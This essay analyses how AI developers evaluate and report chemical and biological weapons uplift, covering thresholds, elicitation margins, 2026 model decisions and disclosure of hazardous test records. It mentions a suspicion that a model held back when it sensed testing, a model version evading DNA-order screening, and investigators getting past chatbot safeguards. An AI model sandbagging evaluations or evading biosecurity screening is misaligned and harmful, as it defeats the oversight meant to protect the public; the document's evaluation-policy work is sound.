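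ChemCrow's builders added a check that stops the system when a request involves a known chemical weapon or a controlled precursor, but this doesn't show what the system could do without the check. Boiko and colleagues instead measured how their system responded to harmful requests. In an early version of their paper, they asked it for 11 illegal drugs or chemical weapons, and it offered a plan for four. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. They didn't test whether the plans would work.

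Since then, many of these tools have become standard in general models. The UK AI Security Institute expects "science agents" to speed up the design and running of experiments, and says they may open some tasks to people without specialist knowledge. Public tests of chemical risk have not kept up. DualChem, WMDP-Chem and the institute's chemistry sets all consist of questions, although the main lesson of 2023 was that tools can correct the mistakes a model makes when it answers alone. A chemical equivalent of ABC-Bench, with harmless tasks for an agent to complete, would be more informative.

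### No public trial of chemical uplift

No controlled trial that measures uplift for chemical weapons alone appears to be public. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies with human participants from 2023 to 2026, classes the trials by RAND, OpenAI and Zhang and colleagues as biological. The closest to a chemical trial is a 2024 Anthropic trial that mixed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Thirty experts took part in three groups, using Claude 3 models that included a helpful-only version, and Anthropic found no significant uplift.

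If the trial's two groups were equal in size, each had ten people. Groups that small give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The trial could easily have missed a useful gain. Its result also can't be attributed to chemistry, because the tasks were mixed. Claude 3 is several generations old.

Hong and colleagues' biological data don't show whether a model would help more or less with a chemical task than with a biological one. Chemistry relies on different manual skills, and mistakes can injure the person making them. A model might help more if the main difficulty is planning a reaction, or less if it is getting controlled materials. The large gains on written biology tasks can't be assumed to apply to chemistry either, because they depend on what the control group could already find online, which may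 differ for chemistry.

A proxy trial seems feasible. Novices could make a harmless compound in a supervised teaching laboratory, with or without a model, and staff who didn't know which group a sample came from could measure its amount and purity. These measurements would also show partial progress that a pass/fail score would miss. For example, if a procedure has five steps and people keep 60% of the material at each, they end up with about 8% of the maximum possible. If a model's advice raised the share kept at each step to 80%, they would end up with about 33%, roughly four times as much, even if every participant in both groups passed.

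Such a trial would still leave out controlled materials, large quantities and delivery, which no responsible researcher could test with novices. But it would measure how much a model helps people do chemistry, instead of relying on an assumption taken from biology.

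## How results are turned into a risk level

A capability threshold describes what people could do with a model, but an evaluation produces test scores, trial results and specialists' opinions. The developer has to decide whether that evidence means the model has reached the threshold and needs stronger safeguards.

### The thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher threshold for help with new weapons. The table paraphrases Anthropic's definitions from its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

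| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help with making or obtaining a known type of weapon and using it, with potentially catastrophic results |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic technical background | Meaningful help with creating a known biological or chemical threat |
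| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and using a new weapon without the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise need |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | A highly dangerous new threat, or a complete production process that the model runs without people |

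OpenAI measures uplift for its High threshold against the tools available in 2021. A trial whose control arm uses today's internet may therefore understate that uplift.

The companies accept similar kinds of evidence but use it differently. Anthropic draws on automated tests, uplift trials, outside assessments and red-teaming by outside experts, though it may skip the expensive ones for a model that isn't its most capable. OpenAI uses separate tests for its High and Critical levels, and many of them have an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached that level. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold on its tests, low enough that a model should reach it before becoming dangerous. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift.

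### Showing that a model is over a threshold, or under it

Suppose a developer treats 70 points on a test as a sign of danger, and a model scores 55. The result is reassuring only if better elicitation would add less than 15 points. In general, if *S* is the reported score, *L* the limit and *g* the most that a realistic attacker's elicitation could add, the developer can rule out a score at or above the limit only if

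*S + g < L*

If the model had scored 75, the developer wouldn't need to estimate *g*, because more elicitation can't undo a success. The developer would still have to argue that a score of 75 on the test corresponds to real help for an attacker. To show that a model is safe, a developer has to defend the elicitation as well as the test.

A margin of fifteen points is fairly narrow. The UK AI Security Institute gained nearly ten points on computer security tasks by working on a scaffold for two weeks. Sampling error also reduces the margin. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 55 has a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true score could be 65, leaving only five points to cover gains from better elicitation.

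The allowance is hard to quantify, as Anthropic's experience shows. Its first safety policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin to cover models trained with more computing power. In a 2024 review that is still on its policy page, the company admitted that its evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It couldn't predict the buffer confidently with existing techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

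In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But if elicitation helped as much on these tests as on those Davidson and colleagues surveyed, leaving out a single technique could have used up most of a sixfold buffer.

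When a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can compare the harm from omitting safeguards that were needed with the burden of applying safeguards that weren't. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do harm 50 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent half of that harm. They are worth applying if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 4%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation shows why a developer might apply safeguards to a model that is probably below the threshold.

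### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of uplift its policy addressed. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to computer security, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next model.

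The precaution has since become routine. In July 2026, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones it had treated the same way. Anthropic also argues that the exact answer matters less once safeguards are in place. That is reasonable, but it means the public may never learn which model first crossed the threshold, or whether any has.

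OpenAI's classification of GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life-science organisations, shows how much the treatment of refusals can matter. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. On a test of biological risk knowledge, the two compared as follows:

| Model | Questions refused | Score with refusals counted as wrong |
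|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

Since the weights are identical, the 15-point difference probably comes almost entirely from refusals. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High on this test is 80%, so even GPT-Rosalind-6 falls below it if refusals count as wrong. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, because safety training may hide some ability. The model scored 85.0% on that measure.

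After every refusal was counted as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 was above the indicative threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at High. This adjustment probably overstates what the model knows, but that is the right way to err when the purpose is to rule out danger. It does not account for what the model could do with better prompts or tools.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a revised definition

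In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but described this judgement as much less clear than for its previous models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is compatible with the CB-2 judgement because a model can greatly help a capable team without replacing the rare specialist the team lacks.

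Anthropic had revised the wording of CB-2 only two weeks earlier, on 26 May, to match the threat it was concerned about more closely. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of the change, the earlier version focused on models helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic calls the revision a clarification.

Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 sounds close to that earlier description, so the new wording may have determined the outcome. The new definition is more specific, which is an improvement. But rewriting a threshold just before a close decision makes the decision harder for outsiders to trust, even if the company had good reasons.

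### Claude Opus 5 and three protein-design runs

In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was below CB-2 because it was less capable in this area than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already judged to be below CB-2. Any mistake in the Mythos 5 decision would therefore also affect the Opus 5 decision.

Because it didn't expect Opus 5 to advance the frontier, Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials. It tested several versions, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test. It had also set a level of "notable capability" for each:

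| Test | Relevant threshold | Notable level | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding detection by DNA suppliers | CB-1 | All 10 cases | 7 of 10 |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above it |
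| Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Basic use of a specialised protein model | Above it |

Opus 5 reached the notable level on both CB-2 tests, scoring about the same as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic could not have ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5 based on the scores alone.

It relied instead on a small set of further experiments, in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project by itself. The goal was to produce 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. One run delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on part of the goal. The other delivered nothing and produced no output for its last eight hours. Anthropic says that Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work.

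Three runs are very little evidence. If both models had the same chance of success and exactly one run succeeded, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. Better elicitation might also have prevented the failure, perhaps with an instruction to submit designs before checking them. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which would notice that its model had produced nothing for eight hours.

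Anthropic had somewhat better evidence from another version of the RNA test, which gave the models scored reports from earlier attempts to learn from. Each model made eight attempts, and Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure. The ranking may well be right, but it depends on a judgement about which tests resemble real research. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers, which is a reason to leave a wide margin for error.

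### GPT-6.2 and the Critical threshold

In November 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High in biology and chemistry and said it was beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model's scores were slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra's on the tests for High and slightly higher overall on the tests for Critical.

Outside testers disagreed about how much the model had improved. Sequitur Research found large gains. In Sequitur's exploratory test, the model had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including designing the experiment and recovering from mistakes. But OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold yet for concerning uplift on this test (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Until it sets one, OpenAI would have to decide case by case what even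 a very high score means.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on molecular biology and rare expert knowledge. SecureBio had less than three weeks between first access and its final report. It found that an early version with the classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous task, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The outside test therefore improved the safeguards, although the model stayed at High.

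OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. They found it weak at open-ended thinking about new threats. However, they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge looking for ideas. The Critical level depends partly on what an expert could do with the model, so weak results from novice-style prompts do little to rule it out.

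thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was under test and held back. OpenAI did find more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. But ordinary differences in training could also produce a mixture of small gains and losses, and nobody has shown that the model's biology scores rise when it thinks the work is real. The suspicion is a reason to widen the allowance for the elicitation gap, though it doesn't establish by how much.

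### Small gains over several steps

A developer may find that a model helps only a little with each part of a project and conclude that the total risk is small. If a project has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole project succeeds with probability

*pⁿ*

If a project has five steps and a 50% chance of success at each one, it succeeds 3.1% of the time. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the project succeeds 7.8% of the time. Making each step 1.2 times as likely to succeed makes the whole project about 2.5 times as likely to succeed, because 1.2⁵ is about 2.5.

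Real steps are not independent, mainly because the same person carries them all out. In an extreme case, half of the people can do all five steps and the rest can do none. The success rate is still 50% at every step, but it is also 50% for the whole project. If a model raises both rates to 60%, the project is only 1.2 times as likely to succeed. Real groups fall somewhere between this case and full independence, which may be one reason the gains in the Active Site laboratory trial didn't multiply across its core tasks.

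If people also get a second, independent attempt at each step, their chance of success per step is 75% without the model and 84% with it. The model then raises the chance of completing the whole project from about 24% to 42%. The ratio falls to about 1.8, but the absolute gain grows from less than five percentage points to 18.

One very hard step can make gains on the others almost irrelevant. If a model raises the chance of success on each of four steps from 50% to 60% but leaves the fifth at 1%, the whole project's chance of success about doubles, from 0.06% to 0.13%, which adds fewer than one success per thousand attempts. A model that helped only with the fifth step, raising it from 1% to 10%, would increase the project's chance of success to about 0.6%.

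A developer therefore needs to know how often people succeed at each step after completing the ones before it, and where they get stuck. Tests of separate skills don't show this, and they may also leave out some steps. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood, while most evaluations concentrate on designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory.

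### Novices or trained people

CB-1 and High are mainly about people with little training, while CB-2 and Critical are mainly about capable teams and experts. Researchers disagree about which group matters more.

One reason to focus on novices is that they far outnumber specialists. Suppose a country has 100 million adults without relevant training and 100,000 specialists, and the same share of each group would attempt an attack. Novices would then make 1,000 attempts for every one by a specialist. A model that raised novices' chance of success by 0.01 percentage points would add as many successful attacks as one that raised specialists' chance by 10 percentage points.

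Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a similar concern in an essay that Transformer quotes. He warns that powerful AI could give malicious but otherwise average people abilities they now lack, and that it might let experts cause destruction on a larger scale.

One reason to track uplift for trained people is that they will probably benefit from a better model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If a developer waits for novices to succeed in a trial, experts may already have been getting dangerous help for a year or more. Trained people also need help with fewer steps, and a successful attack by a capable team could do much more harm than one by a beginner.

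Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use them. The rarity of attacks is good evidence that few specialists want to carry one out, but much weaker evidence about how much a model would help the few who do, or a state or group that recruits them.

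In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That phrase also covers much legitimate research, so the report doesn't establish that the scientists intended harm.

The two positions lead to different tests more than to different conclusions. The total number of successful attacks depends on both groups, but a trial with undergraduates can't measure what a model adds to a trained virologist. The lack of laboratory trials with trained people therefore matters most for decisions about CB-2 and Critical.

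### Sceptical reviews and replies

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on two possible dangers: language models that provide information and plans, and specialised AI tools that help people design biological material. It found the studies immature, often speculative, and limited in their methods and openness. It concluded that the models and tools of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for better threat models and more rigorous tests.

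Their conclusion about risk concerned 2024 models and can't be extended to 2026 models, which do much better on written tests. Their criticism of methods still applies to some 2026 decisions, which depended on a handful of experiments or on two experts' opinions.

In a 2025 review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg doubt that high test scores show much about real danger. But a developer whose model scores highly can't use the tests to rule the danger out either, so precautionary safeguards make sense in that case.

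Sceptics can fairly reply that precautionary safeguards based on weak tests will never be lifted, because each new model scores higher, and that biologists doing legitimate work will face more refusals. Developers could answer this by stating in advance what result would persuade them to relax the safeguards, such as a large trial in which trained people gained almost nothing from a well-elicited model. The definitions of CB-1 and High don't include such a condition.

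### What the law requires on elicitation

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Developers can help show that they comply by signing the code of practice, which is much more specific. Signatories promise state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk that testers underestimate a model or that the model deceives them. The code mentions adjusting the computing power used for each answer, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. At a minimum, the testers' elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could realistically do and how people are likely to use the model.

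Signatories to the code also agree to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should cover uncertainties such as inadequate elicitation. This is close to the condition *S + g < L*, but the code sets no value for *g*, so a developer still has to judge how good its attackers are. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and assess whether a model has reached them. The law counts expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It sets no standard for elicitation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes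 effect in January 2027, was amended and now largely follows California's approach.

A developer in California could therefore test a model with plain prompts, get a low score and comply with the law, as long as its framework allowed this and it described the result honestly. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that presented the score as proof of safety might break it. But a regulator would first have to show that better elicitation would have changed the result.

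## What is published and what is withheld

A regulator who wants to show that better elicitation would have changed a result needs to know how the developer tested the model. A scientist needs the same information to check the developer's conclusion. But the record of a thorough test can be an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spreads.

Publishing a test record becomes more hazardous as the elicitation improves. A record of one plain question and a vague answer would not help an attacker. Specialists who spend weeks learning how to get the most from a model produce well-chosen prompts, useful software and answers they have checked and corrected. Readers need those details to judge how close the score is to the model's limit, but an attacker could use them as a manual.

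### What each part of the record reveals

| Part of the record | What a reader could check | What a misuser could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Whether the test covers relevant work, and how hard it is | A list of problems that specialists consider important |
| Prompts | How much expertise and effort the testers supplied | Wording that gets better answers or fewer refusals |
| Scaffold | Whether the software raised or limited the score | A ready-made tool |
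| Transcripts | Whether failures came from refusals, simple errors or lack of knowledge | Working advice, with the follow-up questions that improved it |
| Model answers | Whether the graders marked fairly | Hazardous instructions, if the answers are right |
| Grading guide | Whether the answer key is correct and the pass mark sensible | Answers that specialists have already verified |
| Scores | How the model compares with experts and other models | Which model to try |
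| Failure points | Why people or models failed, and whether a newer model would help | Where to look for expert help |

The grading guide may be the most dangerous item to publish, because a guide for a hazardous task often contains a correct answer. A novice who asks a model the same question many times usually can't tell which answer is right, but even a list of what a good answer includes would help them pick it out.

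Scores carry the least hazard. They tell a misuser which model is most capable, but anyone can find that out roughly by trying several.

Proxy tasks reduce the conflict between publishing enough detail for readers to check a study and withholding detail that could help an attacker. Hong and colleagues could publish the exact pass marks for all five tasks in the Active Site trial because the materials posed little risk and the tasks were deliberately kept separate rather than forming one project. Readers can therefore check how strict the marking was, but the tasks are less like a real attack.

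### The hazard of revealing what stops people

Publishing which step people still fail at is a less obvious hazard. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a beginner has a 60% chance of completing each of four of them but only a 5% chance of completing the other. The beginner will complete the whole project about 0.6% of the time. Now suppose the beginner can get expert help with one step, raising the chance of completing it to 90%. A beginner who picks that step at random will complete the project about 3% of the time on average, while one who has read which step is hardest will complete it about 12% of the time. The publication makes success almost four times as likely without explaining how to do any of the steps.

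Publishing which step is hard helps an attacker less if the difficulty is obvious to anyone with some training, or if a beginner would discover it by failing at that step. It also helps defenders, because a developer can concentrate its safeguards on that step and a government can watch the materials or services it requires.

Publishing the reanalysis of the Active Site trial was fairly easy to justify. It found that many novices with models had failed because of planning mistakes, some of which came from bad advice. Homeland Security News Wire reported this as a sign that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The finding corrected a reassuring interpretation of the trial, and an attacker would learn little from mistakes that 2025 models made on a harmless task. A finding that current models fail at only one particular step of a hazardous project would be much more useful to an attacker.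 Evaluators should take such a finding to developers and governments before they consider publishing it.

### How evaluators handle sensitive material

Even a private test set can leak, so SecureBio's published principles list further protections for its tests. SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with no one, and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. A much lower score on the separate set would suggest that a model had seen the other questions. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests to detect leaks, withholds the solutions from developers, and gives them only overall scores so that they can't train a model to do better on particular tasks.

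Some test material is useful only while it is unpublished. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner describes based on the GPT-6.2 card, tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model couldn't have been trained on them. Once the academics publish the results, a model could score well from memory, and OpenAI will need new ones.

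A ten-member advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the ethical risks of publishing the Active Site trial and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the board. Frontier Model Forum represents AI developers, including those whose models the trial tested. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and nothing suggests that they influenced what was published. Still, a board without funder representatives would have been more convincing, especially since the main result was reassuring for the industry.

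The trial has other protections against selective publication. Hong and colleagues registered it before it began, so outsiders would have noticed if the main result had never appeared. They published their analysis code and the program that assigned participants to groups, which used a public source of random numbers so others could check the assignment. None of this material is hazardous. Their data availability statement lists the registered plans but no transcripts, so most scientists can rerun the analysis code but can't read what the models told the participants.

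Confidentiality agreements prevent some specialists who test models from describing what they found. Journalists also withhold details. *The New York Times* did not name the pathogen in its April 2026 account of Relman's conversation with a chatbot, which was sensible but made the chatbot's advice harder to check.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, faced the same problem in tests that didn't involve biological or chemical weapons. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, its investigators got past the safeguards of four chatbots and assembled attack plans that the office considered largely viable. The office withheld the prompts and methods, and its detailed findings don't identify the chatbots. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked where the details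 in the plans had come from, which determines how much uplift the chatbots gave. The office could help readers by publishing what share of the essential details came from the chatbots, without publishing the details themselves.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises the Canadian position as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which means withholding hazardous datasets and insights into defeating safeguards. This is a reasonable general rule, but it leaves evaluators to decide what counts as hazardous.

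SecureBio applies a more specific test. It withholds material covered by the prompts that models should refuse under BioTIER, and material it considers hazardous after consulting academics, civil society or governments. It would be inconsistent for SecureBio to publish answers that it thinks a chatbot should refuse to give. However, SecureBio wrote BioTIER, so the outside consultation is an important check on its judgement.

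### The STREAM standard

The STREAM reporting standard is the most detailed attempt to specify what a public report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, performance, baselines and interpretation.

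A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting its minimum, and nothing otherwise. For elicitation, a report meets the minimum by stating how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and whether they gave it tools or a scaffold. For full credit, it must also describe the process for designing prompts, the limits on time and computing, and the data used for any fine-tuning.

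Under the items on interpretation, developers should report what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how long they had to study the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. Developers might prefer to leave these details out.

Under one of STREAM's two methods for handling hazardous detail, a developer can black out parts of an example question as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen and the laboratory steps but show the question's structure, the number of hidden steps and the approximate length of the hidden text. They also state how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test. OpenAI published redacted questions of this kind from its 2024 trial with GPT-4.

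If redacting sensitive material isn't enough, the developer can give it to an independent party, such as a government institute. The developer loses no points for leaving the material out of the report if it discloses there that it shared the material and includes a statement from the reviewer.

STREAM measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could describe a bad test perfectly and get full marks, though readers could then see that the test was bad. Information counts only if it appears in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert baseline published only in another paper.

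A more serious gap is that the first version of STREAM covers benchmarks but offers only preliminary guidance, or none, on human trials and red-teaming, which are often the most important evidence. Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, rested mostly on red-teaming, so a report could score well on STREAM and still explain little about such a decision.

### How three reports measured up

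In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. They chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
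| Labelled confidence interval on that test | No | No | Yes |
| Example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full account of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on ProtocolQA | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met 8 of those. Each company could therefore make its reports much better just by disclosing the kinds of information that another has already published.

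The missing details could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single answer, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio later used its recommended version, in which the model has to find all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI mentioned the format but didn't explain how it might affect the result.

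Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model outscored the experts on three tests and perhaps matched them on three more. The comparison on the virology test favours the model, because the experts had taken a harder version. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only recalling facts.

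Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and a critic might weigh the criteria differently. To guard against mistakes, they had two people assess most of the tests separately and invited the companies to object. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores don't show whether developers have followed it since. No similar scoring of the 2026 reports appears to be public.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits an Anthropic card with covering tools, agent software, helpful-only versions and extended reasoning. A reader who knows only that the testers used these elicitation methods can't judge how hard they tried. That requires a good description of each method, which is harder to provide than a list.

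The more recent cards contain some useful details. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes the protein-design project fully enough to show how few runs the comparison used. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 describes the style of prompt its two pandemic experts used, which shows that the exercise was a weak test of expert use. These details would be almost useless to an attacker. Length alone doesn't make a report informative, as the complaints about Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon show.

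### Summary numbers and delayed release

One of STREAM's invented examples shows how a developer could report the gain from elicitation without publishing the prompts. In it, a model scores 47% with standard methods, 53% with a better scaffold, and 64% with that scaffold, more computing power and the best of five answers. These scores would show readers how much effort matters without revealing anything to an attacker except that trying harder helps.

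Summary numbers can't reveal a wrong answer key or a badly written question, however. Someone independent still has to read the test.

Delaying publication works well for problems that a developer can fix. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, including a weakness in how one version refused hazardous requests. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, when describing the weakness could do little harm. Because the account came out after the release, outside scientists couldn't use the findings to object beforehand.

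Delaying publication offers much less protection when the information is hazardous biological knowledge, because a correct laboratory method is as useful to an attacker next year as it is today. It also offers little protection when the findings concern an open-weight model, because the developer can't correct the model after release.

### Outside evaluators and confidential reviewers

A developer that uses a confidential annex publishes a redacted report and gives the full record to a reviewer, who publishes a conclusion. If the reviewer writes only that the elicitation was adequate, readers are trusting the reviewer instead of the company and have no more evidence than before. A useful statement would also cover what the reviewer saw, how long they had, and which points they disputed. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting evaluations that covers much of this, including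 the evaluator's access, resources and conflicts of interest.

An outside evaluator who can run the model learns more than one who only reads an annex, because they can try methods the developer missed. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio's public summary also shows how to report a hazardous workaround without describing it. The summary disclosed that a helpful-only version had found a way past certain systems that screen DNA orders, that this workaround was already known, and that an attacker would find it inconvenient in practice. Readers can't check for themselves that it is inconvenient, but they can ask another reviewer to check that specific claim.

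Independent evaluation is harder to secure. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticising the standard arrangement in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessment can confirm a company's claims and add independent methods and expertise.

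SecureBio's rules address several of the remaining conflicts. It sometimes takes money from developers to cover its costs, but it discloses the funding and never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redaction affects its conclusions. METR's agreement for reviewing the gpt-oss study was much weaker, because it gave the developer approval over the published account. Even with its stronger rules, SecureBio depends on developers for access to the next model.

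A government institute can be less dependent on the industry. UK AISI's chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists and machine-learning engineers, and its research is meant to inform decisions by governments and developers. The institute could plausibly read a full record, rerun the important parts and store the result securely.

But governments still rely on companies' cooperation, because a company can usually decline a confidential review, and few governments are equipped to carry out a demanding one. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings, which concerned computer security, six days after the announcement. It has £360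 million of government backing, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it called the world's first organisation dedicated to AI biosecurity. The government's text, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will collaborate on research.

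The AI Biosecurity Lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, not to test whether models help people make weapons. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will receive £100 million of a £165 million programme, and the other £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures.

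The money for testing models in the same round of funding went to the AI Security Institute, which will get an additional £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Eastern Eye also reports that details of the biosecurity lab's remit have yet to emerge.

The lab could still improve evaluations indirectly, since its biologists will learn what the best models can do in demanding research. But the lab would be a poor choice of reviewer for developers' confidential evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic could provide up to two-thirds of its announced resources, by stated value, and it will depend on them for access to models. Those arrangements are much better suited to developing defences than to judging donors' safety claims.

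### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

The best practical argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes. Marcus could challenge OpenAI's statistics on the GPT-4 trial because the company had published detailed results. Ho and Berg combined scores from company reports and research papers to show that models had approached the limit on most public biology tests. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial changed the apparent reason for many of the failures.

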